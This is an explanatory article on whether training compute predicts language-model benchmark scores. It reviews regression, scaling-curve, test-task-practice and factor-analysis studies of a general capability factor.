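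A few models in Epoch's data show how widely scores vary relative to compute, even on GPQA Diamond. The compute figures for Mistral Large and GPT-4 are rough outside estimates.

| Model | Release of the tested version | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 67B | January 2024 | 8.0 × 10²³ | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
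| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 45% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 34% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% |

DeepSeek doubled its score in four months with about 25 per cent more compute. On the fitted line, that much extra compute corresponds to a gain of about one point. DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-4 by nine points with about a twentieth of the compute. In mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 58 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B scored 39 per cent, although they came out two months apart and used almost the same amount of compute. That 19-point gap is larger than the average gain from ten times the compute.

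Both sets of curves are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI notes that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperform older ones with the same compute, so a line fitted to the older models predicts scores that are too low for the newer ones. The fits also leave out many of the best models because Epoch had no compute estimates for them. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, scored 81 per cent on MATH Level 5, while Llama 3.1 405B scored 45 per cent. At 17 points per tenfold increase in training compute, closing that gap with training compute alone would take about 130 times as much.

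### A regression on 809 models

A better analysis has to separate the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure of ability is MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with scores rescaled so that random guessing earns zero. They fitted this equation:

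ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score and C is its training compute. The term δ depends only on which of three periods the model was released in, and captures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends only on the developer, and captures what the researchers call "secret sauce": better data, better engineering, or larger models used as teachers. The remainder, ε, is specific to the model.

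The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. A score of 50 per cent has log-odds of zero, and adding 0.69 doubles the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Using log-odds gives the S-shaped curve that test scores tend to follow, because the same step in log-odds changes the score by many points in the middle of the scale and few near either end.

Mertens and colleagues estimated β, the increase in log-odds from ten times the compute, at 0.79. That would lift a score from 50 to 69 per cent, from 10 to 20, or from 90 to 95. The standard error of 0.19 is large, so the gain from a 50 per cent start could plausibly be between about 10 and 26 points.

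Dividing the other terms by β converts them into equivalent amounts of compute. For example, models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first, after adjusting for compute and developer. Dividing 0.69 by β, which is 0.79, gives 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5, so shared progress raised scores as much as using about 7.5 times the compute. The table converts the main results into scores for a model that starts at 50 per cent.

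| Difference between two models | Equivalent factor of compute | Change in log-odds | Score, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute | 10 | 0.79 | 69% |
| Last period instead of first | 7.5 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 90th instead of 10th percentile for efficiency among one developer's models | 41 | 1.27 | 78% |
| Made by Microsoft instead of a small developer | 61 | 1.41 | 80% |
| 95th instead of 5th percentile for compute | 1,321 | 2.46 | 92% |

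The spread in scores among a single developer's models is the strongest evidence against using compute as a proxy for ability. Two models from the same company, trained in the same period with the same compute, can easily differ by 28 points. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experiments, fine-tuning and specialisation account for much of this spread.

The equivalent compute factors look more dramatic than the score differences because they depend on β. When β is small, compute has a weak effect on scores, so matching even a moderate difference takes a very large amount of it. For the ten major developers, β was 1.10 among the smaller half of their models and 0.47 among the larger half. The same 1.27 gap in log-odds would equal a factor of about 14 at the higher β and more than 500 at the lower one. The score differences are therefore safer to quote.

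The 7.5-fold shared progress also came early. Adjusted log-odds rose by 0.70 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024, but did not rise further in the third. Among the major developers alone, the shared gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Other methods give different rates of progress.

### Variation across models and performance at the frontier

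"Is there 'Secret Sauce' in Large Language Model Development?" estimates that differences in compute account for 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45 per cent across the 122 from major developers. The paper also attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute, which is a separate estimate that is easy to confuse with the share of variation.

The 32 and 45 per cent figures are the shares of the variation in scores attributed to compute. The effects of compute, date and developer overlap, so Mertens and colleagues added them to the regression in every possible order and averaged how much each improved the fit, a method called a Shapley decomposition. Across all the models, developers account for 14 per cent of the variation and shared progress over time for about 7. The remaining 47 per cent is specific to individual models. Some of that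 is unavoidable, because the sample includes 770 leaderboard entries built from 211 base models. Entries that share a base model have the same or nearly the same compute count, so compute cannot explain why one fine-tuned version scores higher than another.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure describes how the best models reached their scores. Llama 2 70B was the top model of the first period, with about 10^23.9 FLOP and a score of 30 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the top model of the last period, with an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP and a score of 85 per cent. The researchers added up the terms of the equation for each model and found that compute made up 77 per cent of the total for Llama 2 and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5.

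Any factor's share of a score depends on a partly arbitrary starting point, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret. The log-odds rose by 2.5. The roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, while the model-specific term fell by 1.3. Compared with OpenAI's other models, GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would suggest, possibly because the equation uses one slope for models of every size. With the slope of 0.47 for the major developers' larger models, compute would contribute about 1.7, or two-thirds of the rise.

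Compute can dominate one comparison and explain little in another because the two comparisons cover different ranges of compute. Suppose that compute is unrelated to everything else that affects scores. The share of variation it explains is then:

share = b²s² / (b²s² + r²)

Here b is the gain in log-odds for a tenfold increase in compute, s is the standard deviation of log₁₀ C across the sample, and r is the standard deviation of the log-odds among models with equal compute. The correlation between compute and log-odds is the square root of the share. Every row of the table uses b = 0.79 and r = 1.1, which roughly reproduce the 32 per cent for all 809 models, and only the range of compute changes.

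| Compute at the 95th percentile, relative to the 5th | Share of variation explained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4% | 0.21 |
| 44 times | 11% | 0.34 |
| 1,300 times | 32% | 0.56 |
| 86,000 times | 54% | 0.73 |
| 3.8 million times | 67% | 0.82 |

Ten times the compute has the same effect on a model's score in every row, but a researcher will report a strong correlation if they include very small models and a weak one if they compare only this year's leading models. The strong correlation does not help rank rival models whose compute differs by a factor of two or three. Compute also explains a larger share of the variation in scores when models differ less in other ways. Mertens and colleagues think this is why compute explains more among the major developers, since leaving out small developers removes many idiosyncratic models.

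Another weakness of the frontier result is its estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the model's parameter or token counts, so the researchers used estimates for it and 15 other models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website run by an independent commentator. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about a hundred times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute's contribution would fall by 0.79 and the model-specific term would rise by the same amount. When the researchers dropped all 16 models, DeepSeek-V3 became the top model of the last period, and compute's contribution to the rise since Llama 2 fell from 2.9 to 1.5, still about twice that of shared progress.

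The data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, including o1, because nobody had measured the compute those models use while answering. Adding them back does not change the shares of variation but makes progress at the frontier less dependent on training compute. The training compute figures come from the 6ND formula and essentially cover pre-training. They include fine-tuning tokens where developers disclose them, but these make little difference. The results therefore apply to the period before reasoning models became common, and they probably overstate how much of more recent progress came from pre-training.

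They also rest mainly on one benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, compute remained the largest influence at the frontier, at 73 to 75 per cent. The estimate of shared progress increased from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the estimated spread among one developer's models increased from 41-fold to 186-fold. The researchers suggest that some developers may have worked specifically on mathematics.

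Compute mattered much less away from the frontier. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro used 10^23.1 FLOP. By the last period, an Nvidia model reached that level with 10^21.4 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this reduction. If small developers are included, the compute required fell by a factor of about 8,000.

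### The best score at each level of compute

Even if compute cannot predict a particular model's score, it may still predict the best score developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Poor fine-tuning can make a good base model score badly, so the average score at each level of compute partly reflects how many developers fine-tuned poorly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2 per cent of models built with a given amount of compute exceed.

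They avoided using the highest score because a single suspicious model could determine it. One example is a small Llama model that someone had fine-tuned and named "Benchmaxx". It scored 83 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, and 48 per cent on MATH Level 5. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36 and 8 per cent. The highest score also tends to rise as people try more models, even if methods do not improve.

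Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose parameters anyone can download. They fitted an S-shaped curve of the 98th percentile against the pre-training compute of the base model. At 10²⁴ FLOP the curves gave these scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | 98th percentile at 10²⁴ FLOP | Curve over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% | Rising somewhat |
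| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied difficult tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Rising |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps about stories | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

To test whether the relationship between compute and scores was stable over time, the study divided the models into four periods, from mid-2024 or earlier to March 2025. It fitted a curve to one period, intended to lie above 98 per cent of models' scores, and tested it on the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of that target. More than the intended 2 per cent exceeded the curve in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in instruction-following, particularly in the earliest comparison.

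The stable result for MMLU-Pro seems to conflict with the 7.5-fold shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found on the same benchmark, but timing probably explains most of the difference. Mertens and colleagues estimate almost no further shared progress after June 2024, when the comparisons by Zhang and colleagues begin.

MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks with rising curves, are also those on which post-training helps most. Base models fall far short of the best attainable score on both, but already come close to it on MMLU-Pro. Pre-training compute is therefore a more stable guide to a model's knowledge than to skills that developers can add afterwards. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, by the end of the period covered by the data, the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach 94 per cent on MATH Level 5 but only 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

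Knowing a model's compute improves the predictions only moderately. In each band of compute, the researchers measured how far the share of new models below the curve was from the expected 98 per cent. The average error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignores compute and predicts the same top score for every model. The 2.2-point error is not trivial, since only 2 per cent of models should be above the curve.

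However, this way of counting makes the baseline look better than it is. A line above every small model has 100 per cent of them below it, which counts as an error of just 2 points no matter how high the line is. The researchers also used pinball loss, which takes distance into account but penalises a model above the line 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. On that measure, using compute reduced the error by 21 per cent.

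These tests cover steps of only about three months and levels of compute that appear in both periods, so they don't show that the curves hold for much larger models. Zhang and colleagues also ran one longer check, on 2,400 other models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves still lay above almost all the best scores. The main exceptions were in mathematics, where the gains came mostly from models with a lot of compute. The curves are also of limited use for judging a single model, because they show the best attainable score and a given model may fall well below it.

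### Practice for the test

Part of the apparent improvement at equal compute may come from training models for the kinds of questions used in benchmarks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this from contamination, where a developer puts the actual test questions in the training data. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, for developers to include many other multiple-choice questions or choose training text because it raises benchmark scores.

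They compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices. In their equation, a model's score stays at chance until compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The equation also adds the same amount to every newer model's score, to measure the advantage of newer models at equal compute.

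Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model further on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The extra training took very little compute compared with pre-training.

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' advantage before practice | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
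| Newer models' advantage after practice | within 0.5 points of zero | within 0.5 points of zero |
| Variation explained by compute and date, before practice | 94% | 90% |
| Variation explained by compute and date, after practice | 99% | 96% |

Almost none of the average advantage remained, and the remainder was not statistically significant. The older models had caught up, with some rising more than ten points from chance, while the newer ones gained little. The best scores improved slightly more than the average. The area between the old and new frontiers of score against compute was between a sixth and a fifth of its original size.

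Further experiments support practice as the explanation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave practice to only some of the older models, those models gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K over the rest, slightly more than the newer models' real advantage. Giving all the models further practice removed the difference. The researchers also ran MMLU without showing the four lettered options, and took as a model's answer the option it gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models' advantage nearly disappeared, even though the questions tested the same knowledge. On two other benchmarks that normally use this format, newer models had no advantage until the researchers turned the questions into lettered multiple choice, which gave them a lead of 11 to 12 points. Memorised test questions would not explain why the advantage depends on the format.

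Practice also changes comparisons between developers. Before practice, every model in the Pythia family scored no better than chance, while Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models clearly outperformed Llama 2 models with similar compute. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same curve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that, across all 56 models, practice moved the average model 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking. They think practice may be the main way developers get higher scores from the same compute. They found similar effects on MMLU-Pro, so some of Microsoft's 61-fold advantage over small developers may also come from practice, although neither study tests this.

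Practice also makes sudden jumps in scores easier to predict. The older models' MMLU scores began to rise with compute at about 10²² FLOP before practice, but at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP after practice on 64,000 examples. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then explained 95 per cent of the variation in their scores, up from 63 per cent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had attributed such jumps to the choice of metric and recommended a smoother one, but the jump on MMLU persisted when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used it.

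Better methods may still have contributed. Many newer models are much smaller than the Chinchilla-optimal size for their compute, which should put them at a disadvantage. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B used similar amounts of compute and scored about the same, but the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts nearly 40 per cent more reducible loss for Llama 3 8B than for Llama 2 70B. Other improvements probably made up the difference. None of the models used much more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none was a reasoning model.

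The adjustment also means that the test measures how well a model could do a task after training for it, rather than how well it does the task as released. People who use the released model benefit from whatever practice its developer has already given it. Equalising practice is also difficult, because it requires a large set of suitable examples for each task and the ability to fine-tune every model in the comparison, which outsiders often lack for closed models.

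## Whether many task scores reflect one general ability that grows with compute

More compute raises average scores reliably within one training recipe and less reliably across developers. But an average can rise because models improve at everything or because they improve a lot at a few things. To tell which, researchers check whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the others. If so, a single number can summarise most of the scores, and researchers can study how it depends on compute.

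### Reducing many scores to one number

The eight models in this table are imaginary. Four are older and four are newer, and each has taken three tests.

| Model | Generation | Mathematics | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | older | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| B | older | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | older | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| D | older | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| E | newer | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| F | newer | 80 | 60 | 60 |
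| G | newer | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| H | newer | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between any two of the three tests in the table is 0.8. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. The researcher first rescales each test to have a variance of one, which makes the total variance three, and considers only weights whose squares add up to one. Because every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, the best weights are equal, and the weighted sum has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6. This sum, the first principal component, accounts for 2.6 / 3, or 87 per cent, of the total variance. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

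When k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, and r is not negative, the formula is:

first component's share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Even when the tests are completely unrelated, the share is 1/k for k tests, or 33 per cent for three, so a percentage means little without the number of tests.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where scores come from. In its simplest form, each rescaled score x is the sum of a part due to a shared ability g and a part e that is specific to the test:

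x = λg + e

The loading λ measures how strongly a test depends on g. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Every loading in the example is therefore √0.8, or about 0.89, and the general factor accounts for λ², or 80 per cent, of the variance. The first principal component has a larger share because it also includes some test-specific variance. Researchers often decide how many components or factors to keep by using parallel analysis, which keeps only those larger than random data of the same size would produce.

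Neither method can show what g is. It could be a mental capacity, but anything else that raises all the scores together would produce the same numbers.

### A strong general factor

Psychologists have found for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in language models' scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models, removed near-copies, which left 591, and chose 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. Nine of the tests were parts of MMLU. The table gives the correlations between four of the 12, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description.

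| | GSM8K | Mathematical knowledge | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Mathematical knowledge | | | 0.78 |

All 66 correlations among the 12 tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73. The usual mean for people is 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Some have thousands of questions, and a model doesn't get tired, so chance affects its scores less than a person's. The mean correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human intelligence test, since none covered spatial reasoning, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one but found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge and reading.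 They decline to call the general factor intelligence because an intelligence test is supposed to be new to the person taking it, and models train on so much text that their scores may measure achievement, as a final exam does.

Other sets of benchmarks show the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in scores across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI compared model rankings across a range of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank in another category almost as well as in the same category.

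### How the factor grows with size and compute

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's score on the general factor and its number of parameters. Scores rose steeply between 100 million and about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion, and then rose slowly up to 80 billion. They had too few larger models to continue the curve. Scores on the narrower knowledge and reading factor stopped rising at a much smaller model size.

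The correlation of 0.54 is with parameters, not compute, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in compute. The flattening may have come from too little training text for the model's size, as Gopher's disappointing results did. The figure is therefore only indirect evidence about compute, and the correlation with compute could well be higher.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used compute itself. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that a developer trains in the same way at different sizes. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variance and gave weight to every benchmark. The second mainly reflected mathematics and coding and the third programming, and the three together accounted for about 97 per cent.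 Within each family, a model's position on these components followed a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

S = θ log₁₀ C + ν

S is the model's position on a component, and C is its training compute. The constants θ and ν are specific to each model family. If two families both gain one unit of general ability for every tenfold increase in compute, but one is half a unit higher at the same compute, the other needs 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much compute to match it at any level. If the families also gain ability at different rates, this ratio changes with scale, so no single factor converts one family's compute to the other's.

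For the first component, the line explained more than 90 per cent of the variation within each family. A fit that good in a single family is weak evidence, because most families contain only three to five models, and three random points would fit a straight line that well about one time in five. The evidence comes from the same pattern appearing across families, including some trained mainly on code or on many languages. The models in a family often train on the same number of tokens, in which case compute and parameter count rise together and the fit can't show which of them matters.

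In a more demanding test, Ruan and colleagues used the components to predict performance on complicated tasks. They assumed that this performance depends only on a model's position on the components, not on its family. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require a series of actions. They also used models weaker than Llama 2 7B to predict several of the sudden rises in scores. If the components described only the original benchmarks, they would not have predicted such different tasks. Compute alone would not have been enough either, because converting it into ability requires two constants specific to each model family.

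### An index of general capability

Few models have taken the same tests, since old benchmarks become too easy and developers stop reporting them. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. It also gives each benchmark a slope, which measures how quickly scores rise with ability. A logistic curve with these three quantities has the form:

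score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − d)))

A is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 130 should score 73 per cent on the easy test and 12 per cent on the hard one. A model with an ability of 150 should score 95 and 50 per cent. The fitting program estimates A, d and s from thousands of such scores. If some models have taken both tests, their scores can be used to estimate how much harder the hard one is. The program can then compare a model that took only the easy test with one that took only the hard test.

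The index has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to receive a value, which can shift slightly when new results arrive. The index doesn't use compute as an input, so it is useful for studying how ability depends on compute and whether progress has sped up, without assuming the answer to either.

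However, the index assumes a single ability, so the program would return one number per model even if the scores were unrelated. The evidence for a general ability is instead that scores calculated from the index closely match the real ones, as Epoch found when the index covered 39 benchmarks. A specialised model can still get a low value despite being very good in its own field, so Epoch also publishes separate values for fields such as mathematics. For example, a model with an overall value of 155 might have the mathematics scores typical of a model at 160 but weaker results elsewhere.

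### One ability or many purchases

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for the single dominant dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers have to work on each one individually. Scores would still rise together in that world because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all the abilities this requires.

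Scores would look nearly the same in both worlds, but compute would predict different things. In the deep world, high training compute would be a reason to expect good performance even on tasks nobody had trained for or tested. In the contingent world, it would predict good performance only where the developer had also paid for suitable training data. Compute would still correlate with the general factor there, because the companies that can afford the most compute can usually afford the most data and engineers too.

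Epoch AI removed the first component, which accounted for about half the variance in its data, and found a second of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating a computer and doing office tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic has concentrated on coding and on models that act as agents, and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

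This evidence is also slight because many scores were missing, and Epoch filled the gaps with values from similar models, which could have exaggerated existing similarities between related models. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is probably better evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if every skill came with general ability. But that data could also improve performance well beyond the tasks it was meant for.

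The practice experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues support parts of both views. Practice that took little compute raised the older models' scores, as one would expect if developers raise scores by preparing models for one test at a time. But once every model had been given practice, compute and date explained almost all the variation in scores, so practice seems to have brought out something the models had already acquired in proportion to their compute.

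Epoch suggests separating the two explanations by testing models on unusual tasks and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

### Later models are better at everything

A general factor can also arise merely because models improve over time. In the table of imaginary models, the first component accounts for 87 per cent of the variance across all eight models. But the correlation between any two tests is zero among the four older models, and also among the four newer ones. The whole factor comes from the 40 points that the newer models gained on every test. Mathematics scores therefore could not help someone predict which of two models from the same generation is better at coding.

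Epoch AI warns that a benchmark with results from 2019 to 2025 will correlate highly with almost any other benchmark covering the same years, because GPT-2 is worse than a recent model at nearly everything. Release date and compute are closely related, so the same warning applies to a sample that mixes small and large training runs.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the general factor depends on release date. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. Removing the trend lowered the mean correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 per cent. Shared progress over time therefore inflates the factor, but most of it remains. A model that beats the trend for its date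 in mathematics usually beats it in other subjects too. Compute could still be the reason, since models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

Krakauer's main claim is that the factor has weakened since reasoning models appeared. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately on four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, competition mathematics and HumanEval (programming problems).

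| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

He suggests that developers all trained larger networks on more text in the second period, and then began to specialise. On this view, a second dimension now separates models that search at length for an answer from models that recall a great deal.

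The last row is weak evidence because it covers only four models and four tests. In a sample that small, even unrelated scores would typically give the first component roughly 60 per cent of the variance, because four points always line up to some extent. Krakauer acknowledges that the result can't be tested for significance. The best models were also approaching the maximum score on the old benchmarks, which weakens correlations. The fall between the second and third periods is better supported, and appears again on five benchmarks as a drop from 92 to 77 per cent, although each of those groups had only seven models. Parallel analysis confirmed the first component in every sample large enough to test, and never confirmed a second.

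Krakauer also reports that the benchmarks mostly correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, and concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another. Much of the negative correlation follows from arithmetic. The first component was close to a plain average of five tests. Once a model's average is subtracted from its scores, the remainders must sum to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces a mean correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. But competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, as did GSM8K with programming. The arithmetic doesn't explain why these particular pairs correlate, so they are some evidence for narrower abilities beneath the general one.

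A dominant factor has persisted since the arrival of reasoning models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), an analysis of frontier models from August 2026, reports that the first component accounts for 79.4 per cent of the variance and that parallel analysis keeps only one factor. Krakauer found a similar figure, 77 per cent, after removing the effect of date, though the studies used different tests, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

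### Size and the names of tests

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor found in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. He analysed scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared, and parameter count explained 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor. When he removed the part of each score that parameter count predicted, the mean correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

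Kearns found that model size, one of the two components of compute, drives scores across most of the tasks. This is a serious objection to the idea that language models have a mental capacity resembling human intelligence, because size is a design choice and not an ability. But it tends to support using compute as a proxy, which works only if the thing it measures drives the scores. The correlation of 0.48 that remains after accounting for size shows that something besides parameter count also raises scores together. More training text would do this and would count as compute, but better data and better post-training would also do it and would not count as compute.

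Kearns also left out one task at a time and tried to predict the best models' results on it. Predictions based on the models' scores on the other tasks, using the method of Ruan and colleagues, had less than half the average squared error of predictions based on parameter count alone. Test scores therefore contain information about general ability that parameter count does not.

His proposed alternative, which includes size explicitly, splits the dominant factor into two large ones and a smaller one. The split probably came from converting the scores to log-odds rather than from including size, because he found almost the same three factors when he converted the scores but left size out. All three still rose with size. In *One Capability or Many?*, by contrast, converting scores to log-odds made the dominant component slightly larger. The number of abilities such an analysis finds depends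 considerably on statistical choices.

A more basic problem is that benchmarks may not measure the abilities they are named after. Kearns borrows two requirements from psychology. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and they should do so more strongly than with tests of something else. If scores on one mathematics benchmark correlate no better with scores on another than with scores on a history quiz, they are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

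The data of Ilić and Gignac contain a failure of this kind. Two of their 12 tests used different questions from the elementary mathematics section of MMLU. The two correlated at only 0.35, the lowest of any pair, while their correlations with US history were 0.60 and 0.50. Each had only about 50 questions or fewer, so chance lowers their correlation with each other, but it also lowers their correlations with history. The history questions required models to read long passages, and perhaps any model good enough to do that could also answer many of the other questions.

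Doubt about what a benchmark measures weakens claims about particular abilities more than claims about a general one. A researcher who cannot show that a test measures mathematics can still use it as one of many imperfect measures of overall performance, because the errors of individual tests partly cancel out in the average. This works only if the errors are independent. If developers train for all the well-known benchmarks at once, the scores rise together for a reason that has little to do with ability on unfamiliar tasks, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

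### A common order of learning

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a common structure by tracking the order in which models picked up skills during pre-training, rather than by comparing finished models. They used models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from four families with publicly available copies from different stages of training. They tested about 20 copies of each model on 91 small tasks. Some tasks took a single step, such as turning "run" into "running", while others combined steps, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

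Models first reached 80 per cent accuracy on the tasks in a similar order. This held in all 45 pairs of models, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81 and a range of 0.64 to 0.93. Models learned to copy text first, then to capitalize letters and form grammatical endings, then to translate and recall facts, and last to reason in several steps. Two models of the same size, one trained mainly on ordinary language and the other with an emphasis on code, had a correlation of 0.87, so the order does not depend closely on the mix of training text.

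In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned a combined task no earlier than either of its parts. The correlations between models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They suggest that this definition is misleading, because a weak model can reach most of its own low maximum without being able to do the task.

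A common order fits the idea that models of this kind develop along one path and differ mainly in how far they have got. More pre-training compute would then add skills in a roughly predictable sequence, and a model that could do a hard task could usually do the easier ones. But skills could also appear in the same order without a single underlying ability, because some are needed for others and some occur far more often in text. The tasks were simple and the models small, and the study stopped before post-training, when developers choose which skills to strengthen.

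### From correlated scores to generality

Correlated scores give the most support to generality in the sense of a high average, because they make the average depend less on which tests are chosen. If every pair of tests has a correlation r, the averages of two separate sets of k tests have a correlation of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With six tests in each set and a correlation of 0.68, which Epoch found across categories, the two averages correlate at 0.93. Two examiners who chose entirely different benchmarks would then rank a wide sample of models in nearly the same order. If the correlation between tests fell to 0.3, as it might among rival models of the same size and date, the averages would correlate at 0.72, and the examiners would often disagree.

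The same studies provide much less evidence about whether models are equally good at different tasks. Both factor analysis and principal component analysis depend on how models compare with one another, not on how well they do in absolute terms. If every model scored 30 points lower on spatial puzzles than on reading, the correlations would be the same as if they did equally well on both. All models could therefore share a weakness even if there were a strong general factor, and the larger models could keep that weakness indefinitely as long as they remained slightly better than the smaller ones.

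The factor also doesn't measure the range of a model's abilities, because it covers only the tasks that someone chose to test. The common order in which models learn skills comes closer, since it links more training to a growing list of skills, but only for simple text tasks. Ruan and colleagues extend the range somewhat further by predicting agent performance on tasks unlike those used to estimate the components.

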